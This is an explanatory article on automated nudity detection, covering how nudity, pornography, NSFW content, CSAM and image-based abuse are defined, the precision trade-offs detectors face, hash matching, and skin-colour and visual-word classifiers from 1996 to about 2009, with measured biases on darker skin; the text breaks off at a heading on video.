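# Nudity detection: how classifiers have defined it since 2002, what they are used for, and the dispute over their data

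## What a nudity detector is asked to find

Nudity detection is the use of software to decide whether a picture or video shows a naked body or sexual content. A nudity detector takes in an image and returns either a category, such as "safe" or "nude", or a number, usually between 0 and 1. A higher number means the image more closely resembles the nude examples used to build the detector. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1990s, at first by counting skin-coloured pixels and now mostly with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples.

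Parents and employers were early customers for nudity detectors. The web filters sold in the 1990s relied on lists of forbidden addresses, which the sellers had to extend by hand, and software that examined the pictures themselves was meant to replace the lists. Harmless queries to search engines could also bring up pornography, as Hanov recounts in *Keeping Abreast of Pornographic Research in Computer Science*. Google's researchers later ran a detector over about 1.5 billion thumbnails in under eight hours, on 2,500 computers. Social platforms want detectors because they host more uploads than their staff can look at. Police are also interested, and the Spanish police supplied one research group with 5,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024). The most recent customers are makers of image generators, which produce pictures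 from written descriptions. Akyon and Temizel (2023) describe two such uses in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*. One detector blocks unsafe pictures that Stable Diffusion has just made, and another, from the open-data organisation LAION, removes unwanted pictures from the data before a generator is trained on it.

The history can reasonably start in 2002, when Jones and Rehg published *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*. They built a model of skin colour from nearly a billion labelled pixels, used it in a detector for naked people, and measured error rates that later researchers could try to beat. David Forsyth had already published *Finding Naked People* in 1996, and Jones and Rehg (1999) had presented the skin model at a conference before the journal article appeared.

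### Five terms, and what one must know to apply them

Nudity is the easiest of the terms to define, because it concerns what the picture shows. Jones and Rehg counted a picture as adult if it showed exposed genitals or female breasts. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, uses a similar list of body parts in its current rules, *Adult nudity and sexual activity*: visible genitalia, visible anuses, close-ups of buttocks, and female nipples outside breastfeeding and protest. Two people might disagree about a blurry photograph, but they wouldn't need information from outside the picture to settle it. The list still reflects a choice about what counts as nudity. It leaves out male nipples, so whoever applies the rule has to judge the person's sex first.

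Pornography is usually defined partly by its purpose. Valle, de Avila and colleagues (2011), in *Content-Based Filtering for Video Sharing Social Networks*, start from a common definition, explicit sexual matter meant to arouse, and find two difficulties in it. There is no agreed threshold for how explicit the matter must be, and purpose "is not an objective property of the document". British legislators dealt with the second difficulty by relying on how the content appears. Under the Online Safety Act, content is pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that it was "produced solely or principally for the ...", which a viewer can judge without knowing the maker's actual intent. Valle and colleagues avoided judging the purpose of each video in their test collection by taking the pornographic ones from sites that host only pornography.

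NSFW, "not safe for work", is internet slang that has become a technical label for content one would not want on an office screen, mostly nudity and sex but sometimes gore. Engineers who build NSFW classifiers concede that the term is subjective. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) note that it covers several kinds of content but, for simplicity, use it as a synonym for pornography. Interpreting an NSFW score therefore requires knowing which pictures the developers labelled NSFW.

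Whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depends on the age of the person depicted, which a photograph does not record. The UN Convention against Cybercrime of 2024 sets the line at 18. It covers visual material that shows a child in real or simulated sexual activity, or a child's sexual parts "for primarily sexual purposes", so purpose matters here too. Some treaties, such as the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, reduce the age problem by including people who *appear* to be minors, which a viewer can at least estimate. ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines* (2025), from a network of groups that fight the sexual exploitation of children, advise against the older phrase "child pornography" because it suggests consent and a legitimate genre. CSAM can also include material without nudity. The UN convention covers material showing a child, clothed or not, who is present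 while other people have sex, and it lets states include written and audio material.

*Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2016), by the British law professors McGlynn and Rackley, defines the term as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private, sexual images", and includes threats to share such images. McGlynn and Rackley wanted the term to replace "revenge porn", because many perpetrators are not after revenge and the word "porn" had led some governments to suppose that the law could apply only if a picture was obscene or the perpetrator sexually motivated. McGlynn's *Image-Based Abuse* now lists taking, sharing, soliciting and creating intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. Under the Sexual Offences Act for England and Wales, A commits the corresponding offence by sharing a photograph that shows, or appears to show, B in an intimate state, if B does not consent and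 A does not reasonably believe that B does. A detector that receives only the photograph can judge, at most, whether it shows someone in an intimate state.

Platforms know this, and some enforce a rule they can check in place of the one they care about. Meta removes sexual imagery by default because, it says, some of it may be non-consensual or show minors. As a result, it also removes pictures that consenting adults posted of themselves.

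### Six hard cases

A photograph of a woman breastfeeding may show a nipple, so a detector that looks for exposed body parts will flag it, although Meta's policy allows it. The baby in the picture shows that Meta's exception applies, but the picture doesn't show whether the mother agreed to its being posted, which can matter under English law. Parliament exempted images of things ordinarily seen in public from the intimate-image offence, but excluded breastfeeding from that exemption, so a stranger who posts the picture against the mother's will may be committing a crime, though she may post it herself.

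Meta lets adults see photographs of real-world paintings and sculptures in which nudity is the focus, behind a warning label, but removes digital imagery of nudity whether or not it looks like a photograph. The dictionary definition that Riccio and colleagues quote separates pornography from art by whether the maker meant to stimulate erotic or aesthetic feelings. This doesn't help a classifier, and it helps critics little, because some scholars hold that "pornographic art" is a contradiction in terms and some artists deliberately blur the line. Riccio and colleagues assume for their experiments that all artistic nudity is safe, but admit that any such criterion oversimplifies.

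Medical photographs are harder to classify, because the context may lie entirely outside the frame. Meta allows genitalia in a health setting, under a label, and mentions births and self-examination for cancer. Such a picture may include a hospital bed, but often only the caption shows the setting. ECPAT gives another example in explaining a UN protocol on children's rights. Under the protocol, a photograph of a child's genitals made for a scientific textbook is not pornographic, but the same photograph on a pornographic website may be.

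Rules differ on swimsuits, even though a swimsuit covers nearly everything on Meta's list. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a system for screening images against a written policy, puts micro-bikinis and thongs in a class called "Sexy", along with naked bodies whose genitals, nipples and anus are out of view. The labelling guide in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024), a study of how to make image generators safer, labels partly covered breasts or genitals "somewhat safe" at a beach or swimming pool, where people accept them, but a bikini would lose that label in a bedroom.

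Cartoons raise the question of whether a rule covers people who do not exist. Meta addresses this for adult figures in its rule on digital imagery, and its separate policy, *Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity*, covers invented children in art and AI-generated content. ECPAT counts drawings and animation among the things that can be CSAM, but laws vary. The Lanzarote Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on child protection, lets states choose not to criminalize producing and possessing images of children who do not exist, though only three of the 48 states that have ratified it have used this option. A drawn figure has only an apparent age, so a judge and a classifier both have to assess it from the image.

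The last case is a nude photograph that a woman willingly takes and sends to a partner, who later posts it without her permission. McGlynn and Rackley's definition includes it. The image is the same when she sends it and when the partner posts it, so even a better detector must give it the same score both times.

### From labelled pictures to a score

Most detectors learn their definition of nudity from examples. A developer collects images, usually from the web and without asking the people in them, a practice that is now disputed. People label each image, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. The developer then tests the program on images that were not used in training. This takes care to ensure when a public model's training data are secret, so Riccio and colleagues tested three such models on pornographic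 images posted to Reddit between October 2022 and November 2023, recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them.

A nudity detector learns its definition from the people who labelled its training images, and labellers treat swimsuits differently. Akyon and Temizel compared the label "sexy" in two widely used collections. In LSPD it covers bikinis, lingerie, cleavage and even explicit nudity, while in NudeNet it excludes explicit nudity. A model that has learned LSPD's meaning perfectly will therefore make mistakes when tested on NudeNet. They conclude that the category is not useful in practice and ask for several finer labels on each image.

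The trained detector gives each new image a score. The user chooses a threshold and flags everything above it. Two numbers then describe how well the detector does:

- The detection rate is the share of truly nude images that it flags. Researchers also call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags by mistake.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. A parent setting up a child's tablet may accept many false alarms to miss little, while a photo-sharing site with angry customers may accept more misses to reduce false alarms. Researchers show all the options at once with an ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection). Each threshold gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. A detector that scores images at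 random has a curve along the diagonal. A good detector's curve bends towards the top left corner, which represents catching every nude image and flagging no harmless ones. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen nude image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Riccio and colleagues' results give three such points, if one accepts their assumption that artistic nudes are harmless. NudeNet, an open detector, flagged 95.8% of 3,043 pornographic images and 8.0% of 3,173 artistic nudes from the online collection WikiArt. OpenNSFW2, a version of Yahoo's detector, did worse on both counts, flagging 94.7% of the pornography and 35.8% of the art. Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged only 7.4% of the art but also only 72.2% of the pornography, because it is more permissive about nudity in general, as Riccio and colleagues point out. These false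 positive rates are for paintings and other art, and the rates for holiday photos would be different.

### Why rare nudity spoils precision

A moderator with a queue of flagged pictures cares about a third number, precision: the share of flagged images that are truly nude. Unlike the other two, it depends on how common nude images are in the stream. If *p* is the share of all images that are nude, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

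precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a site receives a million images, of which 1% are nude, and runs a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 nude images and 49,500 of the 990,000 others, so its precision, the share of flagged images that are nude, is about 15%. If moderators spend ten seconds on each flagged image, they work about 160 hours, nearly 140 of them on images that aren't nude. If the false positive rate were 0.1% and the detection rate stayed the same, the detector would flag only 990 images that aren't nude, and precision would rise to about 90%.

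| Share of images that are nude | Precision at a 5% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% |

The detection rate is 90% throughout the table. Many test collections resemble the top row. Valle and colleagues' collection, for example, has 400 pornographic videos and 400 others. A detector that reached 95% precision there could drop to 15%, with the same error rates, on a site where one upload in a hundred is pornographic. Raising the threshold would also lower the detection rate, so moving from the middle column to the 0.1% in the right-hand column while still catching nine in ten takes a better detector.

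### Hash matching

Hash matching, by contrast, recognises copies of pictures that somebody has already identified, and makes no judgement about what a new picture shows. The computer scientist Hany Farid describes the method in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021). A service computes and stores a short fingerprint, or hash, of each offending image, then computes the same kind of hash for every upload and compares it with the stored ones.

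An exact hash such as MD5 produces an entirely different fingerprint if a single pixel changes, so evasion is trivial, though false matches are very unlikely. A perceptual hash is meant to survive small edits. Farid's simple teaching example shrinks the picture to 300 by 300 pixels, cuts it into 36 square blocks, and records the average red, green and blue in each, giving 108 numbers. Two pictures match if the distance between their lists is below a threshold. A looser threshold catches more edited copies but also more unrelated pictures, the same trade-off as with a classifier's score.

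The threshold sets how alike two images must be to match. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, warns that similar-looking images of different things can match, while different images of the same thing do not. Matching therefore does not detect a newly taken nude photograph.

For CSAM and image-based sexual abuse this narrowness is an advantage. Pixels don't record age or consent, but a person who knows or investigates those facts can establish them once, and hash matching applies that finding to every later copy. A good hash also cannot be turned back into the picture, so organisations can share databases without sharing the images. Ofcom has chosen the method for intimate images shared without consent, and its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the date the new measures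 took effect. The code's text, *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), distinguishes verified hashes, where somebody had determined that the image was abusive when its hash entered the database, from unverified ones. The first match with an unverified hash has to go to review. Providers must also weigh precision against recall, taking into account how common such images are on their service, as in the table above. Even a verified hash will still match if the woman in the photograph later decides to publish it herself.

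## Nudity as exposed skin

The first programs that examined pictures for nudity relied on the fact that a photograph of a naked person usually shows a large, connected area of skin. Skin has a fairly narrow range of colours, because blood makes it red and melanin, the pigment that darkens it, adds yellow and brown. A program can therefore look for skin by checking the colour of each pixel, which takes little computing, and then measure how much it has found.

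### Skin first, then limbs

Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler (1996), in *Finding Naked People*, built a program that marked skin-coloured areas and then tried to assemble them into a body. They tested it on 138 pictures of naked people, mostly from the internet, and 1,401 other pictures. It flagged 52% of the nudes, and 60% of the pictures it flagged were nudes. Those figures imply that it found about 72 nudes and wrongly flagged about 48 other pictures, a false positive rate of roughly 3.4%.

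Three years later Forsyth and Fleck (1999), in *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes*, gave a fuller account of the method and a larger test. A digital picture stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (R, G and B), and a brighter lamp raises all three. To cancel out brightness, the program takes logarithms and works with differences between them. Leaving out a scaling constant and a little random noise, these are:

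Rg = log R − log G

By = log B − (log R + log G) / 2

Doubling the light adds the same amount to every logarithm, so Rg and By stay the same. Together they give a hue and a saturation (the strength of the colour). The program marks a pixel as skin if its hue and saturation fall within a range the researchers set by hand and the area around it is smooth, since skin has little texture. Shiny skin reflects the white of the lamp and loses its colour, so the program extends the marked areas into neighbouring pixels that nearly qualify. If skin covers at least 30% of the picture, the program looks for a body.

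The program finds pairs of roughly parallel edges, which might be the two sides of an arm or a thigh. Two of the strips between these edges make a limb if they have similar widths, contain skin and nearly meet at their ends. Two limbs that don't cross make a pair of hips or shoulders if a line about twice as long as a limb's width can join them. The program also looks for a trunk with two thighs, where the trunk is about twice as wide as a thigh. It reports a nude when it finds any one of these groups.

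The test used 565 nudes from erotic newsgroups, books and magazines, and 4,289 other pictures, mostly stock photographs. The skin filter alone flagged 79.3% of the nudes and 11.3% of the others. Adding the rules about limbs cut the false positive rate to 4.2%, but the detection rate fell to 42.7%. The rules failed on close-ups without arms or legs, side views, and limbs that stood out poorly from the background. The skin filter took almost no time, while the search for limbs processed about ten pictures an hour.

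Precision in Forsyth and Fleck's test was 57%, with nudes making up about 12% of the pictures. If 1% had been nudes, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 9%. Because precision depends on this share, Forsyth and Fleck preferred to divide the detection rate by the false positive rate. This ratio was 7.0 for the skin filter alone and 10.1 with the limb rules, so the rules made the system more selective.

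Many of the false alarms came from a few subjects. Forsyth and Fleck sampled 20 pictures from each of many stock-photo discs, and the program flagged 60% of those from the dessert disc and 40% of those from the cavern, Colorado plateau and "cuisine" discs. In *Categorization of Images*, Forsyth (2002) told a workshop that the program was "slightly better at identifying pictures of puddings" than at finding naked people, because an apple tart has skin-coloured strips.

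When a filter's errors cluster by subject, this matters to anyone who wants to classify whole websites, as the designers of a rival system, WIPE (Wavelet Image Pornography Elimination), hoped to do. *System for Screening Objectionable Images* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 1998) describes how WIPE ran each picture through a chain of filters. The early ones set aside icons and drawings and checked colour and texture. The last one used wavelets, a mathematical way of separating coarse shapes from fine detail, to compare the picture with a collection that people had already marked as objectionable or benign. WIPE caught 96% of 1,076 objectionable photographs and wrongly flagged 9% of 10,809 benign ones, taking under two seconds for each. Bilello, who spoke for the WIPE team at the same workshop, reports in *Advanced Techniques for Automatic Web Filtering* (2002) that the 1996 program had needed about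 six minutes a picture.

Bilello reported that a program could classify sites with 97% accuracy by sampling 20 to 35 pictures from each site and calling the site objectionable if 20–25% of them were. Forsyth objected that the calculation assumes errors on different pictures are independent. A program that mistakes one picture of a pudding for a nude will probably make the same mistake with the next, so sampling more pictures from a baker's site won't correct the classification.

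### Counting colours

Jones and Rehg replaced the hand-set range of skin colours with counts from photographs. They took a random sample from a web crawl of about 3 million images, removed the icons and graphics by hand, and labelled 13,640 of the remaining photographs. In the 4,675 that showed skin, someone clicked on a patch of skin and a software tool spread the selection to connected pixels of similar colour. Jones and Rehg threw away the unselected pixels in those photographs, because the edge of skin is hard to draw exactly, and took their non-skin pixels from the 8,965 photographs without skin. This gave them 80,377,671 skin pixels and 854,744,181 non-skin pixels.

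They then made two colour histograms, one for skin and one for everything else. A colour histogram is a table with a cell for each colour, which holds the number of pixels of that colour. Dividing each count by the table's total gives a probability. If *s*(*c*) and *n*(*c*) are the counts of colour *c* in the skin and non-skin tables, and *T*s and *T*n are the totals, then

P(*c* | skin) = *s*(*c*) / *T*s and P(*c* | non-skin) = *n*(*c*) / *T*n.

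P(*c* | skin) is the chance that a randomly chosen skin pixel has colour *c*. The program labels a pixel as skin if its colour is sufficiently more typical of skin than of other things:

P(*c* | skin) / P(*c* | non-skin) ≥ Θ,

where Θ is a threshold. The left-hand side is a likelihood ratio.

Suppose a colour occurs 2,000 times in the skin table, which counts 80 million pixels, and 2,000 times in the non-skin table, which counts 855 million. Its frequency is about 25 in a million in the skin table and about 2.3 in a million in the other. The likelihood ratio is about 10.6, so the colour is more than ten times as typical of skin as of other things.

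Whether 10.6 is enough depends on the threshold, which Jones and Rehg express in terms of costs and of how common skin is:

Θ = (cost of a false positive × share of non-skin pixels) / (cost of a miss × share of skin pixels).

If both errors are equally bad and skin is as common as in the labelled pixels, Θ also comes to 10.6, and the example pixel is equally likely to be skin or not. If missing a skin pixel is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold halves and the pixel counts as skin. In practice, people usually pick the threshold from an ROC curve. *A survey of skin-color modeling and detection methods* (Kakumanu, Makrogiannis and Bourbakis, 2007) gives the rule with thresholds between 0 and 1, so any colour that makes up at least as large a share of skin pixels as of other pixels counts as skin.

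Of the 959,955 colours that Jones and Rehg found in skin, 97% also appeared elsewhere, so the method works only because colours occur at different frequencies in skin than in other things. The best version grouped similar colours together, using 32 levels each of red, green and blue instead of 256. It found 80% of skin pixels with a false positive rate of 8.5%, or 90% with a rate of 14.2%. Jones and Rehg added photographs until the results stopped improving, and concluded that a better skin detector would have to look at areas larger than one pixel.

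### From skin pixels to adult pictures

To judge a whole picture, Jones and Rehg reduced it to seven numbers:

- the percentage of pixels labelled as skin
- the average skin probability of those pixels
- the size of the largest connected patch of skin
- the number of connected patches
- the percentage of colours that appear in neither histogram
- the picture's height
- its width.

Jones and Rehg included height and width because adult pictures often seemed to be shaped to frame a standing or reclining figure. They trained a neural network on 10,679 pictures, 5,453 of them adult, to turn the seven numbers into a score between 0 and 1. They had sorted the pictures by their rule about exposed genitals and female breasts, a classification they call "entirely subjective" in a footnote. None of the seven numbers measures either body part, so a woman in a bikini and the same woman topless could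 have almost the same numbers, though the rule puts them in different classes.

For the test they made two new crawls of the web, one starting from adult sites and one from other sites. They used 5,241 adult pictures from the first crawl and 13,970 harmless ones from the second, leaving out the 6,082 harmless pictures from the adult sites. The detector caught 85.8% of the adult pictures with a false positive rate of 7.5%. The second crawl also shows how such a filter would do in everyday browsing. It turned up only three adult pictures, while the detector would have flagged about 1,050 of the harmless ones.

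Jones and Rehg also tried combining their image classifier with the text of the web page. The search engine AltaVista had a classifier that matched a page's text against a list of objectionable words, and they applied its result to every picture on the page. The text classifier alone caught 84.9% of the adult pictures with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Flagging a picture if either classifier flagged it raised the detection rate to 93.9% and the false positive rate to 8.0%. If 1% of pictures were adult, precision would be about 44% for the text classifier and 11% for the combination, so the combination is better only for a user who minds misses far more than false alarms.

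They compared their detector with the earlier systems by setting it to each system's false positive rate and reading off the detection rate.

| Earlier system | False positive rate | Its detection rate | Detection rate of the colour-histogram detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsyth and Fleck's skin filter alone | 11.3% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| The same filter with limb rules | 4.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| WIPE | 9.0% | 96% | 86.7% |

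Jones and Rehg caution that the three systems used different test sets and different cues, which limits what the comparison can show. They conclude only that colour alone works better than people had expected. Their detector was also fast, taking 43 milliseconds for an average picture, slightly less than it took to read the picture from disk.

Forsyth was less impressed. He suspected, though he wasn't sure, that they had tested on fewer pictures of puddings and deserts than he had. He thought a false positive rate of 8% "completely unacceptable" for anyone except those whose business is to find out who looks at such pictures. He saw a use for detectors in offices and homes, where a manager or parent could announce that a program was saving suspicious pictures and look through them once a week. This use would tolerate many misses but few false alarms, since nobody would take the weekly check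 seriously if the folder were full of harmless pictures.

### Bosson's classifiers and Google's filter

In 2002, *Non-retrieval*, by Bosson, Cawley and colleagues, compared a range of classifiers, the part of a detector that turns measurements into a verdict, to see whether a better one would help. According to *Naked image detection based on adaptive and extensible skin color model* (Lee, Kuo and colleagues, 2007), the 2002 system computed likelihood ratios for colours, measured the resulting patches of skin and passed the measurements to a neural network. The neural network did significantly better than the other classifiers, but Bosson and colleagues judged the error rate of every classifier too high unless it was "deployed sensitively". They showed how to build such a detector into a commercial product with this limitation in mind.

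Google's search filter tested the idea on a much larger scale. Rowley, Jing and Baluja, in *Large Scale Image-Based Adult-Content Filtering*, published its design in 2006. Google had over a billion pictures to process, so they ruled out methods that analyse body shapes, which could take seconds or minutes per picture. They started from Jones and Rehg's histograms and assumed that 20% of pixels are skin. Under that assumption, the example pixel with a ratio of 10.6 has a 73% chance of being skin. They then added measurements aimed at known mistakes:

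- They counted edges inside the skin-coloured areas, because real skin is smooth.
- They counted long straight lines, because doors and brick walls have them and bodies usually don't.
- They measured how varied the brightness was, because icons and other artificial images use few distinct shades.
- They ran a face detector, because a portrait is mostly skin.

The system used the colour of the detected face as a sample of that person's skin to adjust the skin model to the lighting. It also computed nine skin measurements twice, once with the face and once with the face blanked out, so that a large face would not make a portrait more likely to be classified as adult. These measurements, together with nine that did not involve skin colour, made 27. A support vector machine, a method that fits a boundary between two classes of examples, used them to classify each picture. It was trained on 17,300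 pictures, of which 812 were adult.

Rowley and colleagues tested the filter on 51,960 pictures that they sampled uniformly from the internet and labelled themselves. Only 1,331 (2.6%) were adult. The filter caught about half of these with a false positive rate of 10%, or 90% with a false positive rate of 35%. About 12% of the pictures it flagged in this sample would be adult at the first setting, and about 6% at the second. They admitted that the filter raised a large number of false alarms. Google nevertheless used it in its safe-search system, where hiding a harmless picture does the company less harm than showing a child a pornographic one.

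These figures are much worse than Jones and Rehg's, although Google's filter used their skin model and many more measurements. The test pictures probably explain most of the gap. Jones and Rehg compared pictures from pornographic sites with pictures from ordinary ones, while Rowley and colleagues sampled the whole web, where pictures vary widely in quality and colour balance. Rowley and colleagues found no two published systems that had used the same test set, and thought differences between test sets quite likely explained the wide spread of published results. They could make only one direct comparison, by running another group's open-source detector on their own pictures, and their filter was clearly more accurate.

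### Why skin colour misleads

Close-up faces were the most common false alarm in Jones and Rehg's test, since a face that fills the frame is one large connected patch of skin. Rowley and colleagues cite a detector whose false positive rate was 12% on general pictures and 26.5% on portraits. Commercial filters had the same trouble. In *A Critique of Filtering* (2002), Haselton, who ran a website critical of blocking software, tested a program that blocked pictures by counting skin-toned pixels. It scored exactly the same on 50 pornographic pictures and 50 pictures of faces.

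Wood and copper-coloured metal are hard to distinguish from skin because their colours often occur in it. In Jones and Rehg's examples, a photograph of flowers produced only scattered false skin pixels, but a kitchen and a railway track produced dense patches. Patches are the more serious error because the detector looks for connected areas. Sand, rock, bread and animal fur cause similar errors. Checking for texture and straight lines helps rule out some of these things but requires more measurements.

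Pictures of beaches and sport pose a different problem because people in them can show a lot of skin without being nude. A program can detect the skin correctly and still misclassify the picture. Forsyth pointed out that Jones and Rehg's program couldn't tell whether a person was wearing a small bathing costume. The WIPE team's remedy, suggested by Bilello, was to skip pictures from the internet addresses of museums, beach towns and sports events. This works only for pictures whose source someone has already identified, and it brings back the hand-made lists that picture analysis was supposed to replace.

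Every pixel in a greyscale picture has equal amounts of red, green and blue, and in Jones and Rehg's histograms those greys are typical of non-skin. Many of the adult pictures that Google's filter missed were greyscale or cartoons. Neural networks can have the same weakness if they learn mostly from colour. Xu, Sarkar and Abbott (2022), in *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation*, trained two networks to mark skin and then tested them on photographs converted to greyscale. One, U-Net, found almost no skin. When they retrained it on photographs with altered hue, saturation and brightness, its overlap with the correct skin areas rose from under 1% to 69%.

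Light and shadow also change the colour of skin. Jones and Rehg's detector tended to miss shadowed skin, such as an athlete's neck, and skin with very strong colour. Kakumanu and colleagues call changing illumination the most important problem for skin detectors. Forsyth and Fleck had expected it to matter less in pornography, because they had not seen internet pictures with strongly tinted skin and supposed that the people who posted pictures corrected the colours. Lee and colleagues found instead that photographers often use warm lighting to make naked skin look more attractive, which shifts it out of the normal colour range. Since a wider range would also let in wood, sand and food, they sampled the centre of each picture, where the subject usually is, and chose the closest match from five groups of skin colours.

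Developers continued to use skin area after other researchers had turned to learned visual patterns. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) describes a program that flags a picture when the ratio of face skin to all visible skin falls below a chosen threshold, because a naked person shows far more skin than just the face. In the demonstration, five nude pictures had ratios between 0.02 and 0.09, and the program flagged them all. These results don't show how often it would also flag swimmers, whose ratios could be just as low.

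### Darker skin

The builders of these systems believed that they worked for everyone. Forsyth told the workshop that virtually everyone's skin looks about the same in a picture, across racial groups, if one is careful about brightness. This belief had some basis, because people's skin differs more in lightness than in hue, so a method that ignores brightness should treat people more evenly. Forsyth and Fleck wrote that their skin filter seemed to work equally well on all races, but the evidence was thin. It came from 58 pictures of clothed people, and the filter marked the face or a recognisable part of it in only 30. Most of the people in their nude pictures were white.

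Xu and colleagues later reran Jones and Rehg's method on photographs sorted by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade skin from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. They scored how well the marked pixels matched the real skin, out of 100. The method scored 73 to 76 on types II to V, about 65 on type I, and 47 on type VI. Two other colour-based methods also did worst on type VI. In a separate collection of faces, Jones and Rehg's method marked about 20% of the area around African faces as skin, compared with 45–48% for Caucasian, Asian and Indian faces.

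Part of the problem may be that most of the training photographs showed lighter skin. But neural networks trained on the same photographs had a much smaller gap, which suggests that relying on colour alone accounts for a good deal of the difference. One network scored 83 on type VI and about 90 on most other types. Training on recoloured copies raised U-Net's score on type VI from 85 to 86, still below its 89 to 91 on the other types. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), a study of how people judge skin tone, found a similar fault in an automatic skin mask, which picked up background and left out parts of faces, particularly dark ones.

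Xu and colleagues measured skin pixels, so any conclusion about nudity detection is an inference from their results. A detector that finds too little skin on dark-skinned bodies would tend to miss nude pictures of dark-skinned people, but it would also be less likely to wrongly flag pictures of them in swimsuits. Measuring either effect would require auditing the whole detector, including its verdicts, by skin tone.

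## Nudity as a learned visual pattern

From about 2008, researchers began to build nudity detectors that had no model of skin. They borrowed a method from programs that recognise everyday objects, which break pictures into small patches and learn from labelled examples which kinds of patch appear more often in one class of picture than in another. *Bag-of-Visual-Words Models for Adult Image Classification and Filtering* (Deselaers, Pimenidis and Ney, 2008) was the first paper to apply the method to adult pictures. The name "bag of visual words" comes from text classification, where a program can tell a recipe from a football report by counting the words in each and ignoring their order.

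### Counting visual words

Jansohn, Ulges and Breuel (2009), in *Detecting Pornographic Video Content by Combining Image Features with Motion Information*, built a typical version for single frames of video. It works in five steps:

1. The program cuts the frame into overlapping squares of 14 by 14 pixels, moving five pixels at a time. A frame of 320 by 240 pixels gives about 2,850 patches.
2. It describes each patch by 78 numbers, of which 36 capture the coarse pattern of light and dark and 42 the pattern of colour.
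3. It builds a vocabulary from the patches of many training pictures. A procedure called k-means starts with 2,000 provisional centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats. Each final centre is a "visual word".
4. It replaces every patch in a picture with the nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs, so that the picture becomes a list of 2,000 counts.
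5. A support vector machine, trained on the counts of labelled pictures, turns the list into a score.

Nobody chooses or names the visual words. One group might contain patches of smooth, warm-coloured surface, another strands of hair, and another the edge of a dark cloth. A strap or a nipple can therefore add to a different count than plain skin does. The percentage of skin pixels cannot capture this difference.

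For comparison, Jansohn and colleagues also trained a skin detector similar to Jones and Rehg's on the same clips. They reported an equal error rate of 18.4% for the skin detector and 9.9% for visual words. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of pornographic clips missed equals the share of harmless clips wrongly flagged.

The counts leave out where the patches were. This helps with bodies, which can appear in any pose and anywhere in the picture, but it also discards the arrangement of limbs that Forsyth and Fleck had tried to use.

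Deselaers and colleagues took patches only around points that stand out from their surroundings, and included colour because they thought it clearly important for the task. They sorted their 8,500 pictures into several categories so that an administrator could adjust the filter, since a primary school and a university may want to block different things, and parents may want to switch a filter off late in the evening. Their system clearly outperformed earlier ones on these pictures and also did well on two collections of web traffic. According to Perez, Avila and colleagues (2016), in *Video pornography detection through deep learning techniques and motion information*, adding skin features did not improve the system.

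### Topics, and whether colour matters

Lienhart and Hauke (2009), in *Filtering adult image content with topic models*, added a step between the counts and the verdict. A topic model assumes that a small number of hidden themes explain which words occur together. A beach picture, for example, mixes water, sand and people, and each of these tends to produce its own visual words. If *d* is a picture, *w* a word and *z* a topic, then

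P(*w* | *d*) = Σ P(*w* | *z*) P(*z* | *d*),

where the sum runs over all topics. Suppose a grainy patch makes up 30% of the words that sand produces and 2% of those that people produce. In a picture that is half sand and half people, it should make up 16% of the words.

The training procedure estimates both sets of probabilities from the word counts, without labels. This reduces each picture from 500 word counts to 50 topic shares. To classify a new picture, the program finds the labelled pictures with the most similar topic shares and takes a vote of their labels.

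Working with pornography raised ethical and legal problems, so Lienhart and Hauke tuned the system on pictures of bikini models. They used real adult pictures only at the end, and only one person had access to them. The best version detected 92.7% of 2,068 adult pictures with a false positive rate of 1.9%. A version that used only greyscale detected 90.8% with a false positive rate of 2.0%, so colour is not essential. This version compared each small patch with the area around it, which captures texture and shape, and both remain when a photograph is converted to greyscale.

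The false positive rate is less impressive than it looks. The harmless pictures included aeroplanes, motorbikes, guitars and skyscrapers, which few detectors would mistake for a nude. They also included many faces and people, but no bikini pictures. During tuning, the system had to find bikini models, and the best versions found about 91% of them. For the final test, Lienhart and Hauke replaced the bikini pictures with adult ones. The experiment therefore never tested whether the system could tell a bikini picture from a nude, and the fact that its settings carried over easily from one to the other suggests that it might have struggled.

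In the same year, Lopes, de Avila and colleagues found in *A Bag-of-Features Approach Based on Hue-SIFT Descriptor for Nude Detection* that colour mattered a great deal. They compared SIFT, a standard way to describe a patch by the directions in which its brightness changes, with a version that adds the patch's hues. The detector classified 84.6% of pictures correctly with hues and 64.8% without them, where guessing would give about 50%. But they had only 180 pictures, and they sampled patches at points that stand out, while Lienhart and Hauke covered the whole picture with a dense grid. Smooth skin has few such points, which may have handicapped the greyscale version. The two results are compatible if colour helps a detector but isn't necessary when the detector has enough examples and looks at enough of the picture.

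### Video

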